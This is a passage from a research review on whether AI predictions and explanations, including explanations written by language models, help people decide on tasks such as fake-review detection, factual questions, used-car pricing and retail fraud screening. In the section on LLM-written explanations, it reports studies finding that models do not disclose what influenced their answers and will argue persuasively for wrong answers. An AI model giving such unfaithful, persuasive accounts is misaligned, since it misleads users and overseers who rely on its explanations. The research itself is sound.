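The results of a single experiment depend heavily on the task, so several teams have pooled experiments in meta-analyses. The first, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), used nine articles that reported accuracy on classification tasks. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covered 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI, such as language models. AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and the analysis updates automatically as new papers appear.

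The table gives differences in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. If people's accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a difference of 0.5 would be 5 percentage points.

| Meta-analysis | Person with model, compared with person alone | Person with model, compared with the better of the two | Effect of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79), with explanations | – | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30), compared with the prediction alone |
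| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | No significant difference between results with and without explanations |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) | Larger gains over people alone where the AI gave explanations |

The first column is strong evidence that a model's help improves people's performance on average. The estimates are similar across older and newer kinds of AI, and the 2026 figure is based on 1,955 measured effects. The estimates may be somewhat too high, because both of the larger analyses found signs that small studies with large gains were overrepresented. Schemmer and colleagues also estimated that the true effect in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.54 to 1.71, so a model's help isn't guaranteed to improve performance.

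Their 0.59 is not the benefit of explanations alone, since those people also saw predictions.

### How much do explanations add on average?

Of the three analyses, only the 2022 one directly pooled comparisons of predictions with and without explanations. Across 11 comparisons with 999 observations, explanations had an average benefit of 0.07 standard deviations, which was not significant (p = 0.53). In the example with a 10-point standard deviation, this is a gain of less than one point, with a confidence interval from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 3.

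The average effect of explanations in these studies was probably small, but a particular explanation could still do substantial harm or good. The expected range for a new study ran from −0.59 to 0.74. The analysis counted confidence scores as explanations, so Bansal and colleagues' experiments, whose prediction-only group saw confidence scores, contributed nothing to this comparison.

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis has far more data but a weaker comparison. The average gain over people alone was 0.62 in the 142 results with explanations and 0.65 in the 228 without. Compared with the better of person and model, the figures were −0.25 and −0.21. The comparison is weaker because explanations were not assigned to studies at random, and researchers may have added them more often to harder tasks or less accurate models. Vaccaro and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the field put less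 effort into explanations and more into how people and models divide the work.

In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002), which seems to conflict with the earlier results. But this too is a comparison between different studies. The team tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests, and warns against reading the results as cause and effect. Generative AI also tends to give explanations in sentences, which may work differently from heatmaps. The finding is a reason to run new experiments with a prediction-only group, but it doesn't yet overturn the earlier results.

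Perhaps explanations help only when people can learn from experience which ones to believe. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 included conditions where participants learned the correct answers. When people had explanations but no such feedback, they did worse than the better of the person or the model alone by 0.31. When they had both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, though the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero.

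It is plausible that feedback makes explanations useful, but there is little evidence for this so far. The positive estimate comes from 24 results, and none of the studies varied feedback within an experiment. Bansal and colleagues gave everyone feedback after each case. Their participants, working with the model, beat both the model alone and people alone, but they did just as well without explanations, so feedback was not enough to make explanations useful there.

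### When do a person and a model beat the better of the two?

Complementary performance is harder to achieve, and both larger meta-analyses found that the average human-AI pair did not achieve it. The evidence is good for the older decision tasks but more limited for generative AI, where only 171 of the 1,955 effects had a measurement of the AI working alone.

The average hides a large split. In the 2024 analysis, pairs did worse than the better of the two by 0.54 when the model was the stronger partner, and better by 0.46 when the person was. One set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe used the same interface and a model with the same accuracy for different tasks:

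| Task | Person alone | Model alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the model is wrong. Someone who recognizes most birds can see that a prediction doesn't fit the picture, but someone who can barely spot fake reviews has little knowledge to check a prediction against. This would also explain why explanations help the second person so little, since they can't judge the model's reasons any better than its prediction.

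People also often reject correct advice, although over-reliance gets more attention. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, including some from Lai and Tan and from Bansal's team. When the model disagreed with a person's first answer, the person switched only 34% of the time if the model was right, and kept their answer 80% of the time if it was wrong.

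The researchers compared giving people explained predictions with a procedure in which nobody sees any advice. A person and the model answer separately, and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. This procedure was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equal in two and worse in three. Those three all used Lai and Tan's fake reviews, where a human tiebreaker did little better than chance. The comparison somewhat favours the new procedure, because it can draw on two people's judgments instead of one. It needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

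## Do explanations written by language models help more?

Most of those experiments used highlighted words, heatmaps or arguments written by researchers as explanations. A language model can now write a paragraph of reasons for any prediction. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), people rated a language model's explanations of fake-review predictions above highlighted words on all six qualities in the questionnaire, including trust and help with the decision.

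Experiments that measured people's decisions have had less favourable results. Written explanations often made people follow the model more, with little sign that people got better at noticing its mistakes. The two promising exceptions are an experiment with logic questions and a method that trains explanations on people's decisions.

### Reasons for the answer, or reasons the model had?

A SHAP score comes from a calculation on the model, whereas a written explanation is more text from the model and may have little to do with how it reached its answer. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4o to give its decision first and then explain it. Language models write roughly a word at a time, so the explanation can't have influenced a decision the model had already written.

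Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, so the reasoning can affect the answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tests this by inserting a hint into the reasoning of three models, including DeepSeek-R1, and checking whether their answers change. It finds that the reasoning does affect the answers, but that the models don't disclose the influence. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) concerns a different problem, in which a model settles on its answer before it finishes writing its reasons.

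A language model can also argue for whichever answer it is given. For their experiment on factual questions, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues asked GPT-4o why the right answer to each question was correct, and then why the wrong answer was correct (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025). It wrote a paragraph supporting each answer, and the researchers found these paragraphs similar to what it wrote when given only the question.

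People often take a language model's explanation as an account of how it reached its answer. In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT, and nine treated its responses as at least partly describing that process. Three others, who all knew a lot about language models, firmly rejected the idea.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes three qualities of an explanation: faithfulness (whether it matches what the model did), plausibility (whether it seems coherent to a reader) and utility (whether it helps the reader achieve a goal). Someone deciding a case mainly needs utility. A sound argument can help an analyst see that an order is fraudulent even if the model flagged it for other reasons. But the analyst can't learn from an unfaithful explanation that the model relied on something irrelevant, and a plausible explanation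 can make a wrong answer harder to doubt.

### More agreement, whether the model is right or wrong

Marusich and colleagues varied how persuasive the explanations were. In their preregistered experiment, 320 people predicted either whether someone in the 1994 census data had a high income or whether a secondary school student would pass a course. Everyone saw GPT-4o's predictions, which were right about 70% of the time. A quarter saw only the predictions, and the rest also saw an explanation that was neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive.

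Accuracy was about the same in all four groups (p = 0.44), although the researchers had expected persuasive explanations to lower it. People followed the predictions significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none (p = 0.03). The increase was borderline significant for mildly persuasive explanations and not significant for extremely persuasive ones, perhaps because the exaggerated language put people off. In an exploratory analysis, agreement with wrong predictions rose at least as much as agreement with right ones, which would explain why accuracy didn't improve.

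Participants learned the correct answer after every decision. The re-examined meta-analysis suggested that such feedback might be enough to teach people which explanations to believe. If it were, these explanations should have helped.

The used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* had a similar result with a newer model, GPT-5.1. In it, 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars judged whether asking prices were reasonable or too high. The model's advice was right for 75% of the cars. Explanations improved accuracy modestly because they raised agreement with correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but they did not help people catch the model's errors. Even the group shown the most information scored only 66.9%, so every group would have done better by always following the model's advice.

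Some participants also saw two partial assessments from GPT-5.1, one based only on the photographs and the other only on the car's specifications. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two assessments agreed. Agreement therefore said nothing about accuracy, but it still affected people's decisions:

| | Partial assessments hidden | Partial assessments shown |
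|---|---|---|
| Assessments agree: correct advice followed | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Assessments agree: wrong advice overridden | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Assessments disagree: correct advice followed | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Assessments disagree: wrong advice overridden | 46.2% | 46.7% |

Participants seem to have treated agreement between the two assessments as confirmation, although both came from the same model and could share its mistakes. This may have been reasonable, because assessments that agree often are more reliable in real life, and participants got no feedback showing that these weren't. Designers who split one model's opinion into several matching parts risk making it more convincing without adding much evidence.

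### Sources, evidence and contradictions

Kim and colleagues tested whether links to sources help people more than explanations do. In their preregistered experiment, 308 people each answered eight questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4o with an explanation, three links, both or neither. Half of these answers were wrong. The links came from Perplexity, a search engine that uses language models, and led to real and mostly accurate pages.

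| Shown with the answer | People correct when the model was right | People correct when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people agree with the model more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them agree more often when it was right and less often when it was wrong, which is what designers want from an interpretability feature.

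The best choice still depends on how often the model is wrong. In the experiment, people were right 52.6% of the time with sources alone and 47.7% with explanations alone. If the model had been right 90% of the time and people had behaved the same way, they would have been right 69.2% of the time with sources and 72.1% with explanations, and showing both would have worked best, at 74.2%. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot could answer, so the wrong answers often looked more plausible than the right ones. Error recovery would probably be higher on ordinary questions.

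Of the 308 people who had links to sources, 189 never opened one. When the model was wrong, people who opened a source were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but didn't open them. However, people chose whether to click, and those who did may have been more careful anyway.

People also caught more of the wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself (30.3%) than when it was consistent (16.7%). Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. One said that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the populations it gave, 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at about half. The researchers did not plant these contradictions, so something else about those three questions may have contributed. Even when the explanation contradicted itself, people still accepted the wrong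 answer about 70% of the time.

People used evidence much more when it was easier to reach. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, had 208 people assess a fact-checking system based on Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small model with downloadable weights. For each of eight claims, participants saw a verdict of true or false and the model's certainty as a percentage, then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. Before choosing, they could open the two documents behind the verdict without leaving the page, and only three people never did.

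One group saw the usual kind of explanation, which gave reasons for the verdict. A second group saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, which pointed out where passages in the documents agreed or conflicted with the claim or with each other. The researchers hoped the uncertainty explanation would make people more careful. The control group saw only a sentence restating the verdict and the certainty score.

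| | Control | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used correct verdicts | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used wrong verdicts | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |

The type of explanation made no significant difference to how often people used the verdicts (p = 0.164). People used wrong verdicts least often when the explanations covered the model's uncertainty, but they also used correct verdicts least often in that case. Some participants found these explanations confusing. For a claim that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build, the explanation listed one passage that raised the model's certainty and two that lowered it, and readers had to work out what that meant.

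Both kinds of explanation made people less likely to read all the evidence. This may be a reasonable way to save time, but it means that someone who sees a wrong explanation can miss the document that shows it is wrong. Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence let people evaluate the system well whichever explanation they saw. Their experiment can't establish this, because every group had the evidence. Participants also faced no penalty for choosing to do more research, whereas a fact-checker who sent every doubtful claim for more research would get little done.

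### Logic questions and visual puzzles

The strongest result for written explanations comes from Cohen and colleagues, who tested them on two tasks. On visual puzzles, the explanations didn't help. In the staged study, seeing an explanation after the prediction raised people's average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 but not their accuracy. When the model's prediction was wrong, people were right 33.7% of the time both before and after they saw the explanation. In the other puzzle experiment, people who read Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanations corrected the fewest errors, though not significantly fewer than the other groups.

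The researchers then gave 80 science and engineering students ten questions from the American law school admission test. ChatGPT-5 had answered six of them correctly and four incorrectly. The expert explanations came from Bansal's earlier experiment.

| Shown with the prediction | Accuracy | Correct predictions followed | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Probabilities for each answer | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
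| Expert explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| ChatGPT-5 explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

People who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations followed more of the model's correct predictions and corrected more of its mistakes. They scored 72.5% and were the only group to beat the model's own accuracy of 60%. This was probably complementary performance, meaning that people and the model did better together than either would alone. No group worked without the model, but a group that saw its predictions without these explanations scored 48.5%, which would be unlikely if people could score above 72.5% alone.

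The advantage in accuracy is large and statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the evidence on error recovery is weaker. Each group had 20 people and four wrong predictions, so the comparison is between 38 corrections out of 80 and 22 out of 80. Because these all concern the same four questions, one or two obvious mistakes by ChatGPT-5 could have had a large effect. The paper reports the same test statistics for recovery and accuracy, which looks like a copying error, so it isn't clear whether the difference in recovery was significant.

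The explanations may also have helped students understand the answers, which has little to do with judging the model. The researchers recruited the students through university mailing lists in Israel and required good English but did not test it. A short restatement of each answer could help someone reading a dense argument in a second language, whether or not the model chose correctly. That might be a good reason to include such explanations in a tool, but native speakers could benefit less.

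### Training explanations on people's decisions

Developers usually train language models to give correct answers or responses that people prefer. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, instead trained a model to write explanations that lead people to correct decisions. The task was to tell whether a person or GPT-5.4 had written a social media post. The model gave people short hints in a fixed form, such as "Look for em dashes", but no verdict.

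The method has three steps:

1. Collect decisions. Volunteers made 21,263 judgments with hints written by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1. They were right 51.3% of the time, hardly better than guessing.
2. Build a simulator of readers. A set of small neural networks learned from these judgments to predict how likely people are to call a given post AI-written after reading a given hint.
3. Train the writer. Qwen 3.6, a model with 27 billion parameters, wrote several sets of hints for each post and received a higher reward when the simulator predicted that people would decide correctly.

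In the final experiment, 1,277 new participants judged posts that the researchers had not used in training. Estimated accuracy was 50.2% without hints and 63.8% with the trained hints. With five other kinds of hint, all from versions of the same model, it was between 51.2% and 55.2%. The method also worked on speeches from the US Congress, where people had to guess the speaker's party. Accuracy was 61.7% with trained hints, 50.7% with none and 51.2% with hints from an untrained model.

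Two of the weaker versions help explain why ordinary explanations disappoint. For one, the researchers trained the model on 18,891 choices between pairs of explanations. People preferred the resulting hints to the original ones 62% of the time but still judged only about 54% of posts correctly. For the other, Qwen 3.6 simulated the readers and supplied the training decisions. With the original hints, these simulated readers were right 76.4% of the time, compared with 51.3% for real people, so testing on them would have greatly overstated how useful the hints were. Training on their decisions raised real people's accuracy to only 55.2%. Even the simulator built from human decisions overestimated how accurate people would be with the best hints. It predicted 71.2%, but people reached 63.7% before statistical adjustment.

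People with the trained hints may not have been reasoning better about the posts. The model may have learned to guess whether AI wrote each post and to choose hints that conveyed its guess. For AI-written posts, 81.4% of the trained hints pointed to features that people associate with AI, compared with less than 40% for the other versions. A reader who noticed only that a hint sounded suspicious would do well whenever the model had guessed correctly.

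The experiment had no group that saw the model's verdict, so it shows that training can make explanations more useful than other explanations, but not that they add anything to a prediction. Another version of Qwen 3.6, trained to give verdicts, was right 85.6% of the time, so people who copied it would have done far better than people who read the hints. The different versions of the hints were also not all on the website at the same time, which weakens the random assignment, and some comparison groups were small.

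### Does it depend on whether readers can check the reasons?

Perhaps written explanations help when readers can check the reasoning themselves. A logic question contains everything needed to judge an argument about it, so a reader can compare the explanation with the text. With the student data, a reader can confirm that a student has few absences but not that the student will pass, and even sound reasons would leave the outcome uncertain. The results on the factual questions also fit this idea, since people caught more errors when they had sources or when the explanation contradicted itself.

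On the visual puzzles, people missed most of Claude's errors even though all the information was on the screen and anyone could test a proposed rule against the shapes. Cohen and colleagues suggest that it takes effort to translate sentences into shapes, so whether an explanation helps may depend on how much effort it takes to check rather than on whether it can be checked.

Being easy to check isn't enough to make an explanation helpful. The law school questions in Bansal's experiment were just as easy to check, but showing written arguments alongside a confidence score helped no more than showing the score alone. All the "Look for" hints in Shu and colleagues' experiment were easy to check as well, but only the trained ones helped much. One reason is that a feature can be present without being evidence for the answer. The researchers had instructed GPT-5.4 to write like a real Reddit user,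 so a reader who looks for casual language will often find it whether a person or the model wrote the post. A useful explanation has to point to something that is more likely to be present when the answer is right than when it is wrong.

The success with logic questions may also have come from how the researchers asked for the explanations. They told ChatGPT-5 to comment on each of the four possible answers, but told Claude to explain only its chosen answer to each puzzle. Comments on every option let readers compare them, and readers who reject the model's answer already have a case for another one. Each puzzle had eight options, so a reader who spotted a flaw in Claude's explanation still had seven answers to consider, with no explanation for any of them. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the task, the model and the style of explanation all changed together, so they can't say which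 made the difference. A simple next step would be to test one-sided and all-option explanations from the same model on the same questions.

Most of these models are now old. Newer ones may write better explanations, but that doesn't guarantee a better result. Explanations from ChatGPT-5 helped with logic questions, while those from GPT-5.1 did not help people spot bad advice about car prices. Marusich and colleagues ran their prompts through models more recent than GPT-4o, compared the accuracy and the text, and did not expect the pattern to change much. Better models could even make some errors harder to catch. Self-contradiction is one of the few clues in a written explanation that has helped users notice a wrong answer, and better models may contradict themselves less often.

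## Do results from simplified tests hold for people doing their real job?

Simplified tests can lead designers to choose the wrong explanation, although only a few experiments show how results change as a test gets closer to the real job. Most experiments so far have recruited lay people, and some replaced the decision the tool is meant to support with a proxy task, such as predicting the model's output.

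### Guessing the AI's answer or making the decision

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested similar explanations on both kinds of task. Mechanical Turk workers looked at 24 photographs of meals and considered whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI got 75% of the meals right. Its explanations showed either four photographs of meals it treated as similar or a list of the main ingredients it had recognized.

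In the simulation task, 183 people learned the true answer and guessed what the AI would say. In the decision task, 102 other people judged the meals themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's answers with both types of explanation in turn, 19 saw its answers without explanations, and 18 had no AI.

| | Simulation: similar meals | Simulation: ingredients | Decision: similar meals | Decision: ingredients |
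|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who preferred it | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| People who trusted it more | 58% | 42% | 35% | 65% |
| Correct answers when the AI made a mistake | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

People preferred similar meals in the simulation task but the ingredient list in the decision task. They scored the same with both in the simulation, so designers could not have predicted from those scores that similar meals would help people catch the AI's mistakes when deciding for themselves. A designer who relied on preferences from the decision task would have chosen the ingredient list, with which people missed more errors. Preferences in the simulation task favoured the better design, but this was probably luck, given the equal scores.

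The researchers think the difference comes from mental effort, because people have to study the explanation to guess the AI's answer but can judge a meal without reading it. In a third study, 11 people thought aloud while making the decisions, and 8 preferred explanations that showed similar meals, as people had in the simulation task. Talking through each decision probably made them study the explanations more closely. This is a problem for designers, because thinking aloud is a standard way to test an interface.

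Explanations seemed to help in the decision task. People were right 74% of the time with explanations, 68% with only the AI's answer and 46% with no AI. The gain from explanations was statistically significant (p = 0.02), but the analysis appears to treat every answer as independent, which overstates the evidence from a comparison group of 19 people. The comparison between the two explanation types is stronger because each person used both. The researchers also repeated both experiments and got the same main results. But the decision task was still an online quiz for a flat fee, which is only somewhat closer to a real job.

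### Do ratings predict understanding?

User ratings may not even predict how well people do in a simulation task. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) ran 39 tests with undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The students predicted a model's output for film reviews or census data on income, before and after seeing one of five kinds of explanation. The model was wrong on half the cases, so students couldn't succeed just by working out the true answer.

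Two results showed a clear benefit. LIME raised students' accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points (p = 0.014). Explanations that showed a similar known case raised accuracy by almost 10 points (p = 0.032) when students had to predict the model's output for an altered version of a case. Some of these gains may have come from seeing the same examples twice, but students with the other methods also saw them twice and improved less. On the income data, students rated a combination of several kinds of explanation 5.1 out of 7 for showing why the model made its prediction, but it improved their accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points.

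The researchers then checked whether students did better on cases where they had rated the explanation more highly. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. The range for the income data was almost the same. Ratings may be weakly related to accuracy, but they would be a poor way to choose between explanations even if understanding the model were the only goal.

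### The same fraud analysts, tested twice

Two experiments with the online retailer's fraud model show how much the details of a test can matter, even with real users and real data. The earlier one, *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), gave three professional analysts 1,300 past orders to approve or decline. The analysts first saw only the order's data, then the model's score as well, and finally an explanation too. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a method for models built from decision trees.

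| What analysts saw | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Seconds per order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 36% | 60 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25% | 45 |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27% | 50 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 26% | 43 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31% | 46 |

The score made analysts faster but less accurate, and explanations seemed to recover much of the lost accuracy. However, Jesus and colleagues report that the gain over the score alone was not statistically significant. (Amarasinghe and colleagues later described it as significant, which appears to be a mistake.)

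This test differed from the analysts' normal work in several ways. Half of the orders were fraudulent, compared with about 15% of the orders analysts review on the job. Analysts couldn't escalate a suspicious order to a senior colleague. And every mistake counted equally toward accuracy, whatever the order was worth.

When Amarasinghe and colleagues tested the same three analysts again, they restored the 15% fraud rate and the option to escalate, used 500 orders for each display instead of 200 or 300, and added the two placebo explanations. They also measured the financial cost of mistakes.

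### Percent dollar regret

Percent dollar regret compares the revenue lost through wrong decisions with what perfect decisions would have earned, using costs that the researchers estimated from the retailer's data and conversations with the analysts. For an order worth v dollars:

- Approving a genuine order earns 4v, which is the sale itself plus 3v in expected future purchases.
- Blocking a genuine order loses 0.8v. There is a 50% chance of losing the sale (0.5v) and a 10% chance of losing the future purchases (0.1 × 3v = 0.3v).
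- Approving a fraudulent order loses 3v, including the longer-term risks of lax screening.
- Blocking a fraudulent order neither earns nor loses anything.

This gives

regret = (0.8 × value of blocked genuine orders + 3 × value of approved frauds) / (4 × value of all genuine orders).

Suppose an analyst reviews 100 orders of $100 each, of which 15 are fraudulent. Perfect decisions would earn 85 × $400 = $34,000. If the analyst misses 8 frauds and blocks 10 genuine orders, the loss is 8 × $300 + 10 × $80 = $3,200, so regret is 9.4% and accuracy is 82%. Approving every order would raise accuracy to 85% but also raise regret to 13.2%, so at this fraud rate, choosing by accuracy would favour a policy that never catches a fraud.

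Some of these costs, such as the factor of three for a missed fraud, are rough guesses, so the researchers recalculated regret with many other values, including factors from one to six. No combination produced a significant difference between displays.

### Results for the seven displays

Amarasinghe and colleagues assumed that a senior analyst would take ten minutes to decide each escalated order and would always decide correctly. Their average times include those ten minutes. The last column below subtracts them to estimate how long the three analysts themselves took.

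| Display | Regret | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Escalated | Seconds per order | Analysts' own seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% | 79 | 44 |
| Score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% | 51 | 38 |
| Score and SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% | 67 | 48 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% | 66 | 49 |
| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% | 58 | 42 |
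| Score and random inputs | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% | 56 | 49 |
| Score and irrelevant inputs | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% | 62 | 53 |

None of the real explanations reduced regret compared with the score alone, and the placebos did about as well as the real ones. LIME had both the highest accuracy and the highest regret, so a team that looked only at accuracy might have picked it.

Explanations also made the analysts slower. Orders took 16 seconds longer with SHAP than with the score alone (p = 0.01), and 14 seconds longer with TreeInterpreter (p = 0.03). The smaller slowdown with LIME was not significant.

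The last column changes the interpretation of some of these times. The score saved 28 seconds per order, but about 22 of those seconds came from fewer escalations, each assumed to take ten minutes. The analysts themselves were only about 6 seconds faster. They also spent about as long on orders with random explanations as on orders with SHAP explanations, which casts doubt on the researchers' suggestion that the analysts had learned to ignore explanations by the end.

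Analysts said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME, though their decisions were no better with the explanations. They also rated LIME highest for the quality of the information on the screen. In the earlier experiment, the same three people had liked LIME least, perhaps because its explanations hardly varied, with one input appearing in 90% of them. The two questionnaires asked different things, but a team relying on just one of them would have preferred a different method depending on which it used.

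### Why did the two experiments disagree?

Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the different conclusions to their more realistic design. But the results for explanations differ less than the conclusions do, since neither experiment found a significant difference in accuracy between explanations and the score alone. The results differ more for the score itself, which lowered accuracy by 11 points in the first experiment and raised it by almost 6 in the second.

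The fraud rate can't explain this just by changing the mix of cases. If the analysts in the first experiment had behaved the same way with 15% fraud, their accuracy would have been about 77% with data only, 72% with the score and 78% to 80% with explanations. The score would still have appeared to lower accuracy, and adding explanations would still have appeared to reverse the loss.

The analysts' behaviour must therefore have differed. With the score alone, they caught 25% of frauds in the first experiment and 49% in the second. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts expected the usual low fraud rate, which would have led them to approve too many orders when half were fraudulent. But the same expectation would have applied when they had no score, and they caught 36% then. The difference may also be partly due to chance, since the analysts saw only about 100 fraudulent orders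 with the score alone. The second team changed the fraud rate, the choices, the measure and the sample size together, so nobody can say how much each change mattered.

### How much rests on three analysts?

The three analysts were all the fraud experts available for this work. If the retailer only wants to know whether to add a panel to their screens, it has tested the panel on everyone who would use it. Another company can learn much less from the results. The researchers used a regression to adjust for order value and for differences between the analysts, and the slowdowns with SHAP and TreeInterpreter remained, but that adjustment can't show how other analysts would react.

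The order of the displays is a more serious problem. Analysts saw data alone first, then the score, then the real explanations, and finally the placebos. They approved 72% of orders at the start, 81% with the score and 86% by the end. They caught fewer frauds with each of the five kinds of explanation than they had before seeing any. The explanations may have distracted them, or they may have become more lenient as the test went on. In their normal work, they get regular feedback on their mistakes, which might have corrected this and taught them when to believe an explanation.

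The analysts also saw different orders with each display. Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, calculated how the model alone would have done on each set. The model's regret was 16.4% on the orders shown with LIME and 10.2% on those shown with TreeInterpreter. LIME's poor result with the analysts may therefore reflect harder or more expensive orders.

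The confidence intervals are also wide enough to include a useful effect. A rough calculation suggests that SHAP could have lowered regret by about two percentage points or raised it by almost four. A reduction from 9% to 7% would be worth a lot to a large retailer, and this experiment could easily have failed to detect it.

The orders all had middling scores, as in the analysts' normal work, but explanations might work differently in a tool that also shows confident predictions. The explanation for a middling score may include reasons for either decision and so give the analyst little help.

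Despite these problems, the experiment is good evidence that the panels did not greatly benefit these analysts. The slowdown is also credible, because analysts took longer with every kind of panel even though they had more practice by then. The mismatch between confidence and performance is credible too, because confidence rose with the real explanations and fell again with the placebos at the end, so practice alone can't explain the rise.

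### Other jobs and other kinds of help

Two members of the fraud team concluded more broadly, in *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023), that existing explanation methods are not useful for decision-making. Part of their evidence comes from a second project, on matching conference submissions with suitable reviewers. The team tested this with a proxy task in which people chose the document that best matched a summary. Most participants who saw highlights from popular explanation methods thought the highlights were helpful, but this group made worse choices than people who saw only the model's scores.

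Explanations can help people doing tasks from their own field. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports that radiologists and factory workers inspecting electronic products for defects performed better with explanations. The researchers randomly assigned people to see either a score alone or the same score with a heatmap, so the comparison isolates the heatmap's effect. A heatmap may suit inspection because it shows workers where to look, and they can then check that spot. The fraud panel mostly repeated facts that were already on the screen, without showing whether they indicated fraud.

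In the paper-matching project, Chen and Talwalkar's team also tried highlighting phrases in each document that resembled the summary, rather than explaining the model. People with these highlights did better than people who saw the scores alone or with ordinary explanations. One of the ordinary methods did not clearly highlight that river levels were rising, the only detail that distinguished the right article from the others. This result also comes from a proxy task, so it still needs to be tested with the people who assign reviewers.

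### Learning from a few experts

A small team will probably not have enough experts to measure modest changes in rare mistakes. If 15% of orders are fraudulent, 500 orders contain only about 75 frauds. Reliably detecting a fall in the share of frauds caught from 50% to 40% would take around 380 frauds per display, or about 2,600 orders. At 50 seconds each, reviewing those orders would take about 36 hours per display.

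Adding extra fraud cases would reduce the time needed, which is a good reason to use a balanced sample, as Jesus and colleagues did. A team that does this should tell analysts roughly how much fraud to expect and then recalculate the results for the real fraud rate.

Better scheduling would also help, without adding analysts. With three analysts and three displays, all three analysts could review every order, each with a different display, so that no display gets harder orders than the others. Switching displays every few dozen orders would keep practice and fatigue from affecting one display's results more than the others'.

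Teams can also screen explanations on simulated users before taking up experts' time. Martin and colleagues built theirs by training machine learning models to predict fraud from the same information an analyst would see. None of the three explanation methods significantly improved the simulated users' regret, which matches the result for the real analysts. This agreement is only weak support for screening this way, because both sets of results had wide margins of error. The simulated users were also no better than the original model's score at predicting which orders the analysts would call fraudulent. They can suggest whether a display contains useful information, but not whether a person will use it.

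Interviews are another way to learn from a few people. One analyst told Amarasinghe and colleagues that when an explanation made no sense, it was quickest to stop using the explanations. Another checked each explanation against the order's data, which may account for some of the lost time. The analysts wanted to see how accurate an explanation had been for earlier orders, and one asked for all the important information in a single window, to avoid scrolling. A team could try the single window without any explanation method.

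## What have tests with clinicians found?

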